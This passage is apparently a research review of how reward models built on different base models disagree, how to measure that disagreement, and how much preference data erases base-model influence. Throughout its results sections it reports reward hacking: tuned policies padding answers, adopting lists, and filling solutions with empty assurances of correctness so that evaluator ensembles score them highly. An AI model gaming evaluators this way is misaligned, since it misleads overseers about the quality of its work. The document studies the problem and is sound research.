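Some models are visible only through their text. For these, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, sample answers and compare their meanings, for example by converting each answer into a vector and measuring the angle between vectors. Their measure for a given model is

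disagreement = average similarity among its own answers − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers

The first term corrects for a model whose own answers vary a lot. In the yes/no example, let similarity be 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the 0.95 model match 90.5% of the time, and answers from different models match 9.5% of the time, so the disagreement is 0.81. For the two 0.5 models, both figures are 50%, so the disagreement is zero.

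The measure depends on which model's side it is computed from. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.95, the disagreement is zero from the first model's side, because both similarities are 0.5, but about 0.4 from the second's. A search for prompts on which a set of base models diverges should therefore average the measure over every model's side.

Hamidieh and colleagues typically draw two answers from each of five instruction-tuned models, which takes little compute but gives a noisy figure for any one prompt. They also warn that the measure works poorly when a prompt, such as a request for a summary, has many different correct answers. Low similarity could mean the models gave several good answers or several bad ones.

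### Putting reward scores on a common zero

Reward models trained on preference data can be compared directly. The variance of their scores for an answer is a simple measure of disagreement, but it can also reflect arbitrary differences between the models, because the Bradley-Terry formula determines each model's scores only up to a constant C(x) for each prompt x.

Suppose three reward models agree on how much better one answer is than another, but they add constants of 0, 10 and −10 to their scores. The variance of their scores is about 67, entirely because of the constants. The constants also distort combined scores. Unless the models differ by many points about the answers themselves, the median will be the first model's score and the minimum will be the third's, whatever the other two models favour.

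The training term that Eisenstein and colleagues added to pull each pair's scores toward a sum of zero is

η · [r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]²

where η is a small positive number. The term applies only to prompts in the training data. On an unfamiliar prompt, nothing guarantees that the models still share a zero, and those are the prompts on which one wants to measure disagreement. It is safer to take the variance of the difference between two answers' scores, from which the constant drops out, or to subtract each model's average score over the same set of answers first.

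Rank correlation avoids the constant altogether. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt, had pairs of reward models rank them, and computed Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an answer's two ranks and n is the number of answers. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. With five answers, swapping two adjacent answers gives 0.9, whether their rewards were nearly tied or far apart. Rank correlation ignores the size of reward differences, which strongly affects the tuned policy. Five answers is also a very small sample for judging a single prompt.

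### Different tokenizers

Measures based on probabilities assume that the models assign probabilities to the same options. But models from different families usually have different tokenizers, which split text into tokens differently. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3 never produces "2" as the next token after "111+11=12", because its vocabulary has a single token for "122". A model that works byte by byte may give "2" a high probability there. The two next-token distributions would differ greatly even if both models can do the addition correctly.

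Choosing models with matching vocabularies can avoid the problem. Pretraining runs that differ only in the seed share a tokenizer, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 models because their vocabularies align. Christian and colleagues instead limited their comparison of the pretrained Llama and Gemma to 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies, which excludes every answer that either model splits into several tokens.

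One can also score whole texts, since any model assigns a probability to a string. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compares models by their log-probabilities on a fixed set of texts, and *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) converts the differences into estimates of KL divergence in bits per byte. These measure how far apart two models are overall, but the same method could be applied to a single prompt by scoring a fixed list of answers. *TokEval* (2026) recommends dividing scores by the byte length of the original text, because some tokenizers alter the text slightly when they encode it.

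*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that two untrained models can differ by 0.88 bits per byte when both give every token the same probability and their 200,000-token vocabularies were built by different methods. The paper also proves that no score can have three desirable properties at once: only the true distribution scores best, identical predictions score the same, and all untrained models tie. Bits per byte lacks the third property. This is a serious problem for ranking models by quality but a smaller one for measuring disagreement, which mainly requires the second. Still, part of any gap between two base models may come from their tokenizers instead of from what they learned.

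The most thorough way to compare models with different vocabularies is to convert their probabilities to a common unit. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) derives exact next-byte probabilities from a token-based model. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) also offers an exact conversion, and warns that other ways of matching vocabularies may distort a model's outputs. Phan and colleagues convert directly from one vocabulary to another, using a slow exact method or a faster approximation. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) converts models to bytes or whole words.

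The main drawback is computing time. When *TokSuite* (2025) applied the 2024 method, 40 examples took several hours, compared with a few minutes for ordinary scoring. Bytes are also very small units. The first byte distinguishes "Love" from "Freedom" but not from "Life", so one still has to follow each answer to its end.

### Unequal models

If one base model is much weaker than another, they will disagree wherever the weaker one is wrong, and more preference data wouldn't help with that. Hamidieh and colleagues reduce the problem by using models of similar size and accuracy, and they consider equal weights appropriate only when models perform about equally well.

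*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrects for accuracy by calculating how often two models would agree if their errors were independent and counting only agreement beyond that. On four-option questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on about 81% of questions, and two that are each right half the time would agree on about 33%. The correction needs many questions with known answers, so it can't adjust the score for one prompt, and accuracy has no meaning for the "greatest thing" question. But it can help select a set of base models before the comparison starts.

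### Getting base models to answer

The usual way to stop a base model from continuing a question with more questions is to rephrase the request as the start of a document. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) suggests replacing a request for an essay with an opening line such as "This is a 1000 word essay on...", and *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gives base models a statement to complete and tuned models a direct question. *ListQA* (2026), by contrast, puts worked examples in the prompt, because without them a base model's failure to understand the format would look like missing knowledge.

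One can also remove the format from the calculation. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the improbability of a correct multiple-choice answer into three parts: giving one of the listed options at all, choosing the right one, and wording it in a particular way. Only the second part concerns the choice itself. Suppose one base model gives "Love" 2% and "Freedom" 1% and puts the rest on further questions, while another gives them 40% and 20%. Their full distributions are far apart, but after rescaling to cover only the two words, both models give "Love" twice the probability of "Freedom" and the divergence is zero. But the first model's rescaled figures are based on only 3% of its probability, so they may be a poor guide to how it would answer once tuned.

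These remedies all change the prompt or the set of answers, and worked examples can push a model toward one kind of answer. In three pairs of Qwen models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement fell substantially over the first few tokens of context and changed little beyond about 16, so a very short question may also score high merely because it is short. It is sensible to measure each prompt under several phrasings and sets of examples. If the divergence varies as much between phrasings as between prompts, ranking prompts by it is little help in deciding where to collect more comparisons.

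## Do reward models built on different pretrained models part ways during tuning?

They do, at least among small models. Reward models that match human judges about equally well on familiar comparisons rank answers more and more differently as tuning changes those answers, and they disagree more when they started from different pretraining runs than when they share one. But most or all of the reward models give high scores to some of the largest changes that tuning makes. The main evidence comes from two studies from 2022 and 2023, whose reward models had between 117 million and 3 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on today's leading language models, which are far larger.

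### A failed attempt to save labels

Gleave and Irving wanted to cut the cost of human comparisons by collecting only the most informative ones, which is called active learning. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues had used disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to choose comparisons in simulated robotics and Atari games. This method made better use of the labels in about three quarters of the tasks.

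They trained a finetune ensemble on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The copies of the pretrained model differed only in the random starting weights of their final layers and in their data. Each copy was trained on a random half of the comparisons, with each comparison counted twice.

The main test used a model with 417 million parameters and allowed 4,096 labels from a pool of about 93,000 comparisons. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for the one that a selection rule rated most informative. One rule chose the comparison on which the copies' predicted probabilities varied most. Another picked a copy at random and chose the comparison to which that copy gave the highest predicted reward. A simpler rule ignored disagreement and chose the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%. None of the rules did significantly better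 than choosing comparisons at random.

The simpler rule doesn't distinguish between cases where two answers are about equally good and cases where the model doesn't know enough to compare them. Disagreement between copies is supposed to make that distinction, so Gleave and Irving checked whether it was related to the ensemble's lack of knowledge at all.

Human labels are poorly suited to this check because they record which summary a judge chose, not how likely the judge was to choose it. Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They used it to label comparisons for a new ensemble, which was trained on only part of the data. They measured the error on each comparison as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the first model's probability. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about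 0.25 with 3 copies and reached 0.36 with 42, so even with 42 copies disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

The reward models' overall probabilities, by contrast, were well calibrated. Predictions given a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. But the ensemble was bad at distinguishing comparisons it had learned too little about from those that were close calls for the judges too.

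Gleave and Irving's suspicion about shared pretraining rests on a conjecture about fine-tuning. It needs relatively few comparisons because each copy stays close to a model that already represents language well, but this closeness may also keep the copies too similar for their disagreement to be very informative. If so, developers face a trade-off between training on little data and being able to tell what the model hasn't learned from it.

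This was a guess, since Gleave and Irving didn't build an ensemble from several pretraining runs. Another possible explanation is that judging Reddit summaries is a narrow task. If most comparisons in the pool were about equally informative, no selection rule could have beaten random choice by much. Later work gives this explanation some support. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from active selection when tuning models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimization. Its selection rule used no ensemble, so shared pretraining among ensemble members can't have been the cause there. However, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a new selection rule beat existing ones. The failure to beat random labelling is therefore weak evidence about pretraining, and a proper test needed reward models from different pretraining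 runs.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues used five T5 pretraining runs at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each run five times, as described earlier. No run covered the whole collection of web text, so the pretraining seed also determined which part of it each run was trained on.

The reward models were trained for three tasks. For TL;DR, they learned from comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, as in Gleave and Irving's work. For helpfulness, they learned from comparisons between replies from a digital assistant. For XSum/NLI, which rewarded news summaries for being consistent with the article, they learned from individually labelled examples instead of comparisons.

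The 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the same sources, so accuracy alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer one over another. At the largest size, they agreed with the judges on an average of 71.4% of TL;DR comparisons (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% of Helpfulness comparisons (standard deviation 0.6 points).

Models with equal accuracy can still disagree often, though. Two models that are each right 71% of the time could differ on about 57% of comparisons if they never made the same mistake. A more useful measure is how much they differed on answers from a real policy, and whether this changed as tuning changed the policy.

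Eisenstein and colleagues looked first at best-of-n selection, which changes a policy's outputs without training it. One samples n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger n moves the outputs further from what the policy would normally produce. With n = 16, these were the chances that two reward models picked the same answer:

| Reward model size | TL;DR, same pretraining run | TL;DR, different runs | Helpfulness, same pretraining run | Helpfulness, different runs |
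|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 70% | 45% | 62% | 41% |
| 770 million | 65% | 39% | 58% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |

Reward models from different runs picked different answers more than half the time in every case, although they had the same architecture and learned from the same comparisons. Random picks would match about 6% of the time.

The gap between the "same run" and "different runs" columns is the effect of the pretraining seed. It is smaller at 3 billion parameters than at 220 million on both tasks, mainly because reward models from the same run agree less often as they get larger. At the largest size, changing only the fine-tuning seed changed the chosen TL;DR summary 43% of the time. Finetune ensembles are therefore less uniform than Gleave and Irving feared, which slightly complicates the shared-pretraining hypothesis. Three sizes are too few to tell whether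 the trend continues.

Different picks may also be harmless, because two summaries can be nearly tied for first place. It is more informative to check how one reward model's favourites score with the others. For 3-billion-parameter models on TL;DR, the average summary scored 0.67. The best of 64 scored 2.88 with the reward model that picked it, 2.63 with reward models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 with reward models from other runs. About 89% of the apparent improvement therefore remained when reward models from the same run did the scoring, but only about 76% when those from other runs did.

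Part of this is an ordinary selection effect. Any reward model overrates some answers and underrates others, and the highest-scoring of 64 answers is more likely than most to be overrated. Reward models from the same run share some of these errors, so their scores overstate the gain. Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the work, *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, that even this simple method promotes outputs on which reward models are more likely to disagree.

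Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further. Eisenstein and colleagues computed the rank correlation between pairs of reward models every 2,000 steps of TL;DR tuning, using five new summaries per prompt. The average correlation fell during tuning, and it fell most when the KL penalty λ was small. It was substantially lower for reward models from different pretraining runs.

This is the best direct evidence that disagreement grows as tuning moves beyond its data, but it has at least one possible confound. A tuned policy often gives more uniform answers, and five similar summaries are harder to rank consistently than five very different ones, so some of the fall in agreement could reflect this similarity rather than more extrapolation. But disagreement also grows in the best-of-n results, where the policy doesn't change.

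### What combining the reward models gains

Two reward models can disagree without either being wrong. For example, they might weigh brevity and detail differently. But if the differences are partly errors peculiar to each model, averaging the scores should cancel some of those errors and lead to better answers. It should cancel more of them when the models come from different pretraining runs.

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and combined their scores, most simply by taking the mean. They evaluated the selected summaries with a larger T5 reward model, which agreed with the judges on 79.5% of TL;DR comparisons. The win rate is the share of prompts on which this model scored the selected summary above one from the starting policy. When the largest reward models were used to select the best of 64 summaries, the win rate was 90% for a pretrain ensemble, 87.3%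 for a finetune ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Separate pretraining helps modestly, and using a bigger reward model gives a similar benefit. An ensemble of five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter reward models won 85.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as one 3-billion-parameter model. Combining the ensemble's scores with rules that penalised disagreement worked about as well as taking the mean.

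The evaluator had learned from the same comparisons as the reward models, so it might have shared some of their faults. Eisenstein and colleagues also had the answers judged by PaLM 2, a Google language model that hadn't been trained on those comparisons. It also rated ensembles above single models. For best-of-n selection, pretrain ensembles did significantly better than finetune ensembles on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness.

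In reinforcement learning, separate pretraining helped when the policy was free to move further from its starting point, as one would expect if the reward models' errors diverge away from the data. On TL;DR with 770-million-parameter reward models and a strong penalty (λ = 0.3), the larger T5 evaluator gave nearly the same average scores to policies tuned with a single model, a finetune ensemble and a pretrain ensemble (−0.39, −0.38 and −0.38). With a weaker penalty (λ = 0.01), the scores were 1.43, 1.56 and 2.04. The pattern is less clear at the largest size, where the two kinds of ensemble scored about the same when combined by the mean (2.36 and 2.37), but the pretrain ensemble scored higher when combined by the median.

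With the smallest reward models, giving the policy more freedom by lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 made it worse. The evaluator's score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model and from −0.37 to −0.82 with a pretrain ensemble. This is reward hacking, in which tuning raises the reward by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of improving the answers. Using separately pretrained reward models reduced the damage but didn't prevent it.

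On XSum/NLI, ensembles helped little, and pretrain ensembles were hardly better than finetune ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can easily exploit every reward model on this task by producing very short summaries, which contain little that could contradict the article.

### Changes that the reward models favoured together

Tricks of this kind are a serious problem for any warning based on disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways tuned policies differed dramatically from the preference data, and tracked each one while tuning policies against a pretrain ensemble and against each of its members separately.

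On Helpfulness, tuning against the ensemble led the policy to format about half of its answers as lists, as did tuning against three of the five members individually. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists.

On TL;DR, summaries became about twice as long, and the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post also doubled. Judges had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but tuning increased both far more than those preferences warranted. On XSum/NLI, summaries instead became shorter and lost their numbers.

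The list example matters most here because the preferred and rejected replies used lists equally often, so the comparisons contained no visible reason to favour them. Most of the reward models favoured lists anyway. Averaging might have cancelled the effect if the models had differed. We don't know why they agreed. The five pretraining runs used the same architecture and drew on the same collection of text, and perhaps they all picked up an association between lists and helpful writing there. Or the comparisons may have rewarded something else that tends to come with lists, such as covering several points.

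This evidence is a little indirect, because the curves show what each policy did, not how closely the reward models' scores for a given list agreed. Two of the five members also didn't reach the 50% level, so there may have been some disagreement to detect. Still, in one example from Eisenstein and colleagues, every reward model in the set gave a good score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the user.

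Their explanation is that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, where the training examples are, but underestimate it far from those examples. Tuning can push a policy into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose judges compared summaries that differed by about 10 words and slightly preferred the longer ones. Five reward models learn to add between 0.04 and 0.06 points per extra word. Under the Bradley-Terry formula:

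- For a summary 10 words longer, the models put its chance of being preferred at between 60% and 65%.
- For one 50 words longer, they put it at between 88% and 95%.
- For one 200 words longer, every model puts it above 99.9%.

The models always agree on the order, and their probabilities are nearly identical at 200 words, although no judge has seen a summary that long and most might dislike it. The raw scores vary more, with the longest summary leading by 8 to 12 points. But the average lead is 10 points and the spread is only a point or two, so even a rule that subtracts the spread from the average lead would still choose the longest summary.

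When accurate reward models start to disagree about new answers, it is reasonable to suspect that the comparisons didn't determine how to score those answers, and using several pretraining runs makes such disagreement easier to find. Agreement is much less informative, because five seeds of one architecture are a small sample of all the models that would fit the comparisons. Other models that fit equally well might have scored lists low.

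Eisenstein and colleagues confirmed that separate pretraining makes reward models more diverse and their average more robust, but their experiment doesn't fully test the proposed warning. They didn't repeat Gleave and Irving's test to see whether the extra diversity makes disagreement a better guide to errors on individual comparisons. They also compared trained reward models rather than the T5 models before tuning.

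### Evidence from more recent models

Since 2025, several studies have tested parts of this account on newer models, and they show that the choice of base model still matters. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained reward models on the same small set of comparisons, changing only the base model, and found large differences in performance. In the T5 experiment, by contrast, all the reward models were about equally accurate. When reward models from different families disagree, one may simply be worse at the task.

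*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) suggests that quality is the larger factor. It used existing reward models to score every token in their shared vocabulary as an answer, then examined what predicted similar rankings. The best explanation combined the reward models' positions on a public leaderboard with whether they shared a base model, but leaderboard position had a far larger coefficient (0.69 against 0.05).

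Reward models can also disagree when they are built on the same pretrained model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten separate final layers on top of the same frozen Gemma model. The ten reward models disagreed, including about the difference in score between preferred and rejected answers. Arbitrary constants in the scores can't fully explain this, because they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

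Training after pretraining can matter as well. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 17 reward models to tune Tulu 3 8B, which had been fine-tuned on example answers. Reward models built on Tulu 3 generally worked well, but those built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve the policy, even when they scored higher on the benchmark. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the difference between them arose in later training and can't be detected by comparing base models.

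The warning depends more on whether reward models from different families still favour the same bad answers. The T5 runs were closely related, so models from different companies, with different data and architectures, might expose each other's mistakes.

Two experiments suggest that judges built on other pretrained models catch some of the training judge's errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to satisfy rubrics, which list weighted criteria for a good answer to each prompt. During tuning, one model acted as the verifier, deciding which criteria each answer met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked its decisions. With the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini as verifier on medical prompts, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria (counted by weight) early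 in tuning and 65% later. As with the T5 reward models, the gap between the training judge and the outside judges grew during tuning. With a stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%, so the growth depended on the verifier's quality and not only on the models' separate origins.

In the same experiment, the judges also failed together. After medical tuning with the stronger verifier, the panel preferred the tuned model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them. The tuned answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding. The judges came from three companies but reached the same conclusion because they followed the same incomplete rubrics, much as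 reward models in an ensemble can share errors when they are trained on the same preference data.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found shared errors even without shared preference data or rubrics. They tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. The reward was an evaluator's log-probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. When the model evaluated itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer tuning it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had filled with empty assurances that the answer must be correct.

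The next experiment averaged the rewards from four separately pretrained models: the Qwen model itself, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The policy again converged on formulaic patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly. This is probably the most worrying result for the proposal, because the models came from four developers and still seem to have shared a weakness, a general tendency to answer yes.

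The problem isn't limited to small evaluators. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated judges, describes policies tuned against judges that reason before scoring. The policies' outputs also scored highly with a separate judge meant to catch such failures, reaching an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the limitation into a formula. Write each judge's error as c + uⱼ, where c is common to all the judges and uⱼ is peculiar to judge j, and suppose these parts are independent. With J judges:

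variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1) / J

The common error c does not appear in the second line, so disagreement can't reveal it, however many judges there are. Adding judges reduces only the individual errors. In an audit of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that averaging four of them reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would. This figure is rough because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose mistakes look exactly like errors shared by the other four. The audit also didn't compare ensembles from one family with ensembles from several, so it can't show how much different pretraining would help.

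No analysis of the scores alone can find an error that all the reward models share. If every model scores lists one point too high, the scores are the same as they would be if lists were one point better. Telling the two cases apart takes outside information, though perhaps not much. When Rentschler and Roberts showed a single evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the prompts, the collapse that four evaluators together had failed to prevent largely disappeared.

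## How much preference data does it take to erase the base model's influence?

The amount varies. In the best-documented case, it took roughly 100,000 general-purpose comparisons to bring reward models built on Llama and Gemma close together on one kind of question. After the same number, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed clearly from both. A small set of closely relevant examples can reduce the base model's influence much more than a large general set. But if judges are evenly split on a question, comparisons may never erase that influence, however many are collected.

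### "Love" and "Freedom" in ten reward models

Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models, six that started from Llama models and four from Gemma models. They had each model score single words as answers to their 54 questions about the best and worst things. The words came from two lists that psychologists use to analyse text. One list covers agency (individual goals) and communion (relationships), and the other covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

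On questions about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma reward models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which counts as a medium effect. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random rank from the family that favours a type of word would be higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time.

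The two families differ in degree, since both had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. The Gemma reward models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama reward models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, even though that family leans toward agency.

The results for moral themes were less clear. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma ones ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. We would expect a real difference in values to reverse when the question asked for the worst thing, but only the difference in care clearly did. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity tended in the same direction for both kinds of question, so one family may give those words higher scores whatever the question. The differences in agency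 and communion did reverse.

These reward models differ in more than their base. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues report that the choice of base model alone explained about 27% of the variance in token-rank differences among the same ten models in the earlier study, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. But most of this overlaps with the models' leaderboard positions, so comparing released models can't isolate the base model's contribution.

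The pretrained models' own probabilities are better evidence, because they show the same agency and communion split before any tuning. The split also doesn't seem to be limited to small models. Christian and colleagues used the mixture-weighted log ratio to compare instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, in 21 pairings. In every pairing, the Llama model favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to the Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with size.

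### From 13,000 to 630,000 comparisons

To isolate the effect of the starting model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. They used the Skywork dataset, which had about 77,000 comparisons, and sets of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and checked how it ranked agency and communion words as answers to the "greatest thing" question.

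With the Skywork data, the gap between the Gemma and Llama reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. It levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. Both models moved toward each other. The Gemma model began to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama model began to score "families" and "compromises" higher and "accuracy" lower. The comparisons therefore carried some information about these words, even though they were meant for a much more general purpose.

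The researchers don't explain why the movement stopped. A plausible reason is that once each model predicts the recorded choices well, training has little left to correct, and a remaining difference over "Love" and "Freedom" doesn't increase either model's training loss. The training method may also have contributed. It adjusted only a small set of added weights, which might preserve more of the starting point than training the whole model would.

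The final gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models depended little on the choice of dataset, but it shrank as the number of comparisons grew. It took about 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate it. Qwen's influence was more persistent. Its reward model favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and that preference didn't weaken at all during training on Skywork. After 106,000 comparisons from the other dataset, it still differed from both the Llama and the Gemma reward models.

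Two reward models that another team had trained, one on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after a much larger number of comparisons, more than 630,000. That team's method keeps the part of the base model that predicts the next token and adds a regulariser, a training term that preserves the model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues point out that this may also preserve the base model's biases, so the result doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons would be too few with ordinary training. They didn't test whether the remaining differences were due to the method or to too little data.

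The figure of 100,000 covers only one-word answers and two dimensions of value, agency and communion. Some earlier searches for high-scoring answers of a few tokens found similar patterns, but nobody has run the same test on ordinary paragraphs. The controlled runs also started from instruction-tuned models, which already reflected each company's own tuning. They show how long a starting model's influence lasts, but they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later tuning.

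We also don't know how many of the 100,000 comparisons had anything to do with agency or communion. If only a few hundred did, a few hundred well-chosen comparisons might have had the same effect.

### Relevant examples work faster

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* supports this idea, using whole language models that started from untouched base versions. In one task, the models summarised news articles, and an automated judge compared their summaries with human-written ones. Before tuning, Llama-3.1-8B won 16% of the comparisons and OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, won 39%.

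The researchers then created preference data about news by having a larger model write summaries and labelling these as preferred to the originals. After fine-tuning on the new summaries and then direct preference optimization, Llama won 78.5% of the time and OLMo 72.3%. The gap between them had fallen from 23 points to 6, and Llama now led instead of OLMo. With only a tenth of the new data, Llama still won 77.1% of the time.

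These scores measure quality, so two models could win equally often with quite different summaries. The models also learned from example summaries as well as comparisons, so it is hard to attribute the result to the comparisons alone. Still, the result suggests that the relevance of the data can matter much more than the amount.

### When judges are evenly split

The formula for the tuned policy implies a stricter limit. If judges split evenly between two answers, the reward difference is zero and the tuned model keeps the base model's odds of giving one answer rather than the other. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of zero more certain but doesn't change those odds.

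An experiment in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) closely matches this prediction. The researchers used American survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They first fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each on example answers with a different mix of the two parties' views. Among the copies' answers that matched either party's majority, the share that matched the Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%.

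The researchers then tried to bring the copies back to a balance between the two views. A second round of fine-tuning on example answers worked for every copy, as long as the new examples were split almost evenly. With direct preference optimization, evenly split data barely changed the copies' leanings. Copies with extreme leanings returned to balance only when a clear majority of the new comparisons favoured the opposite view.

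If the penalty weight λ is 0.1 and the base model favours one answer by 4 to 1, the other answer needs a reward about 0.14 points higher (0.1 × log 4) to even the odds. That means about 53% of judges must prefer it. If the model starts at 1,000 to 1, about two thirds must. Fine-tuning on examples has no such penalty, and it pushes the model's probabilities toward the proportions in the examples, wherever they started.

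Liu and colleagues removed leanings they had added by fine-tuning, and leanings from pretraining might behave differently. Still, their experiment suggests a limit to the advice to collect more comparisons wherever base models diverge. On questions that split judges evenly, direct preference optimization would preserve the divergence, so developers would have to decide themselves what balance they want.

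In a separate set of runs from the same work, the researchers tested three base models on topics that the training data hadn't covered. The models' answers shifted in the same direction as on covered topics, but by less. Making the mix more lopsided than about 70 to 30 had little further effect.

### Which stage of training removes the influence?

If fine-tuning on examples can reset a leaning so easily, the base model's influence might disappear before preference tuning starts. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in *Value Drifts*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models and tracked the models' stances on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion.

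Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Most of the increase came in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, barely changed the share of neutral answers but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

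Preference tuning on a popular dataset, UltraFeedback, usually changed the stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which seems a little too strong, since one tuning method raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. But they argue convincingly that standard datasets cause little change because the preferred and rejected answers often take nearly the same stance. When they built comparisons between answers with clearly different values, preference tuning could reshape the model's stances.

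This finding and the persistence of "Love" and "Freedom" could both be true if many example conversations show how to answer a question about immigration, but few show how to name the greatest thing ever. A base model's leanings would then survive wherever neither the examples nor the comparisons address them.

A base model's leanings can also survive on topics that the preference data do address. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models situations in which someone must comment on a friend's work, such as a bad cake. From the models' choice of words, they estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to balance the two well. They tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models on two feedback datasets with two methods, for eight combinations in all.

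The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, much as in the reward models. UltraFeedback pushed both models toward being informative, and a dataset that emphasises harmlessness pushed both toward kindness. But the two models did not converge, and Qwen still put more weight on information than Llama in every combination.

The one exception was that all the reinforcement learning runs ended with a similar estimate of the balance the models tried to project. These runs shared a single reward model, so both policies received the same guidance. With direct preference optimization, each policy generalises from the comparisons in its own way, and Qwen ended up much further toward information on this measure. This fits the idea that much of the remaining disagreement comes from how each model extends the data to new cases, but it is only one of several measures.

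Murthy and colleagues also started from instruction-tuned models and trained them for one pass through the data. Longer training might have brought the models closer together.

### Rewards that carry no information

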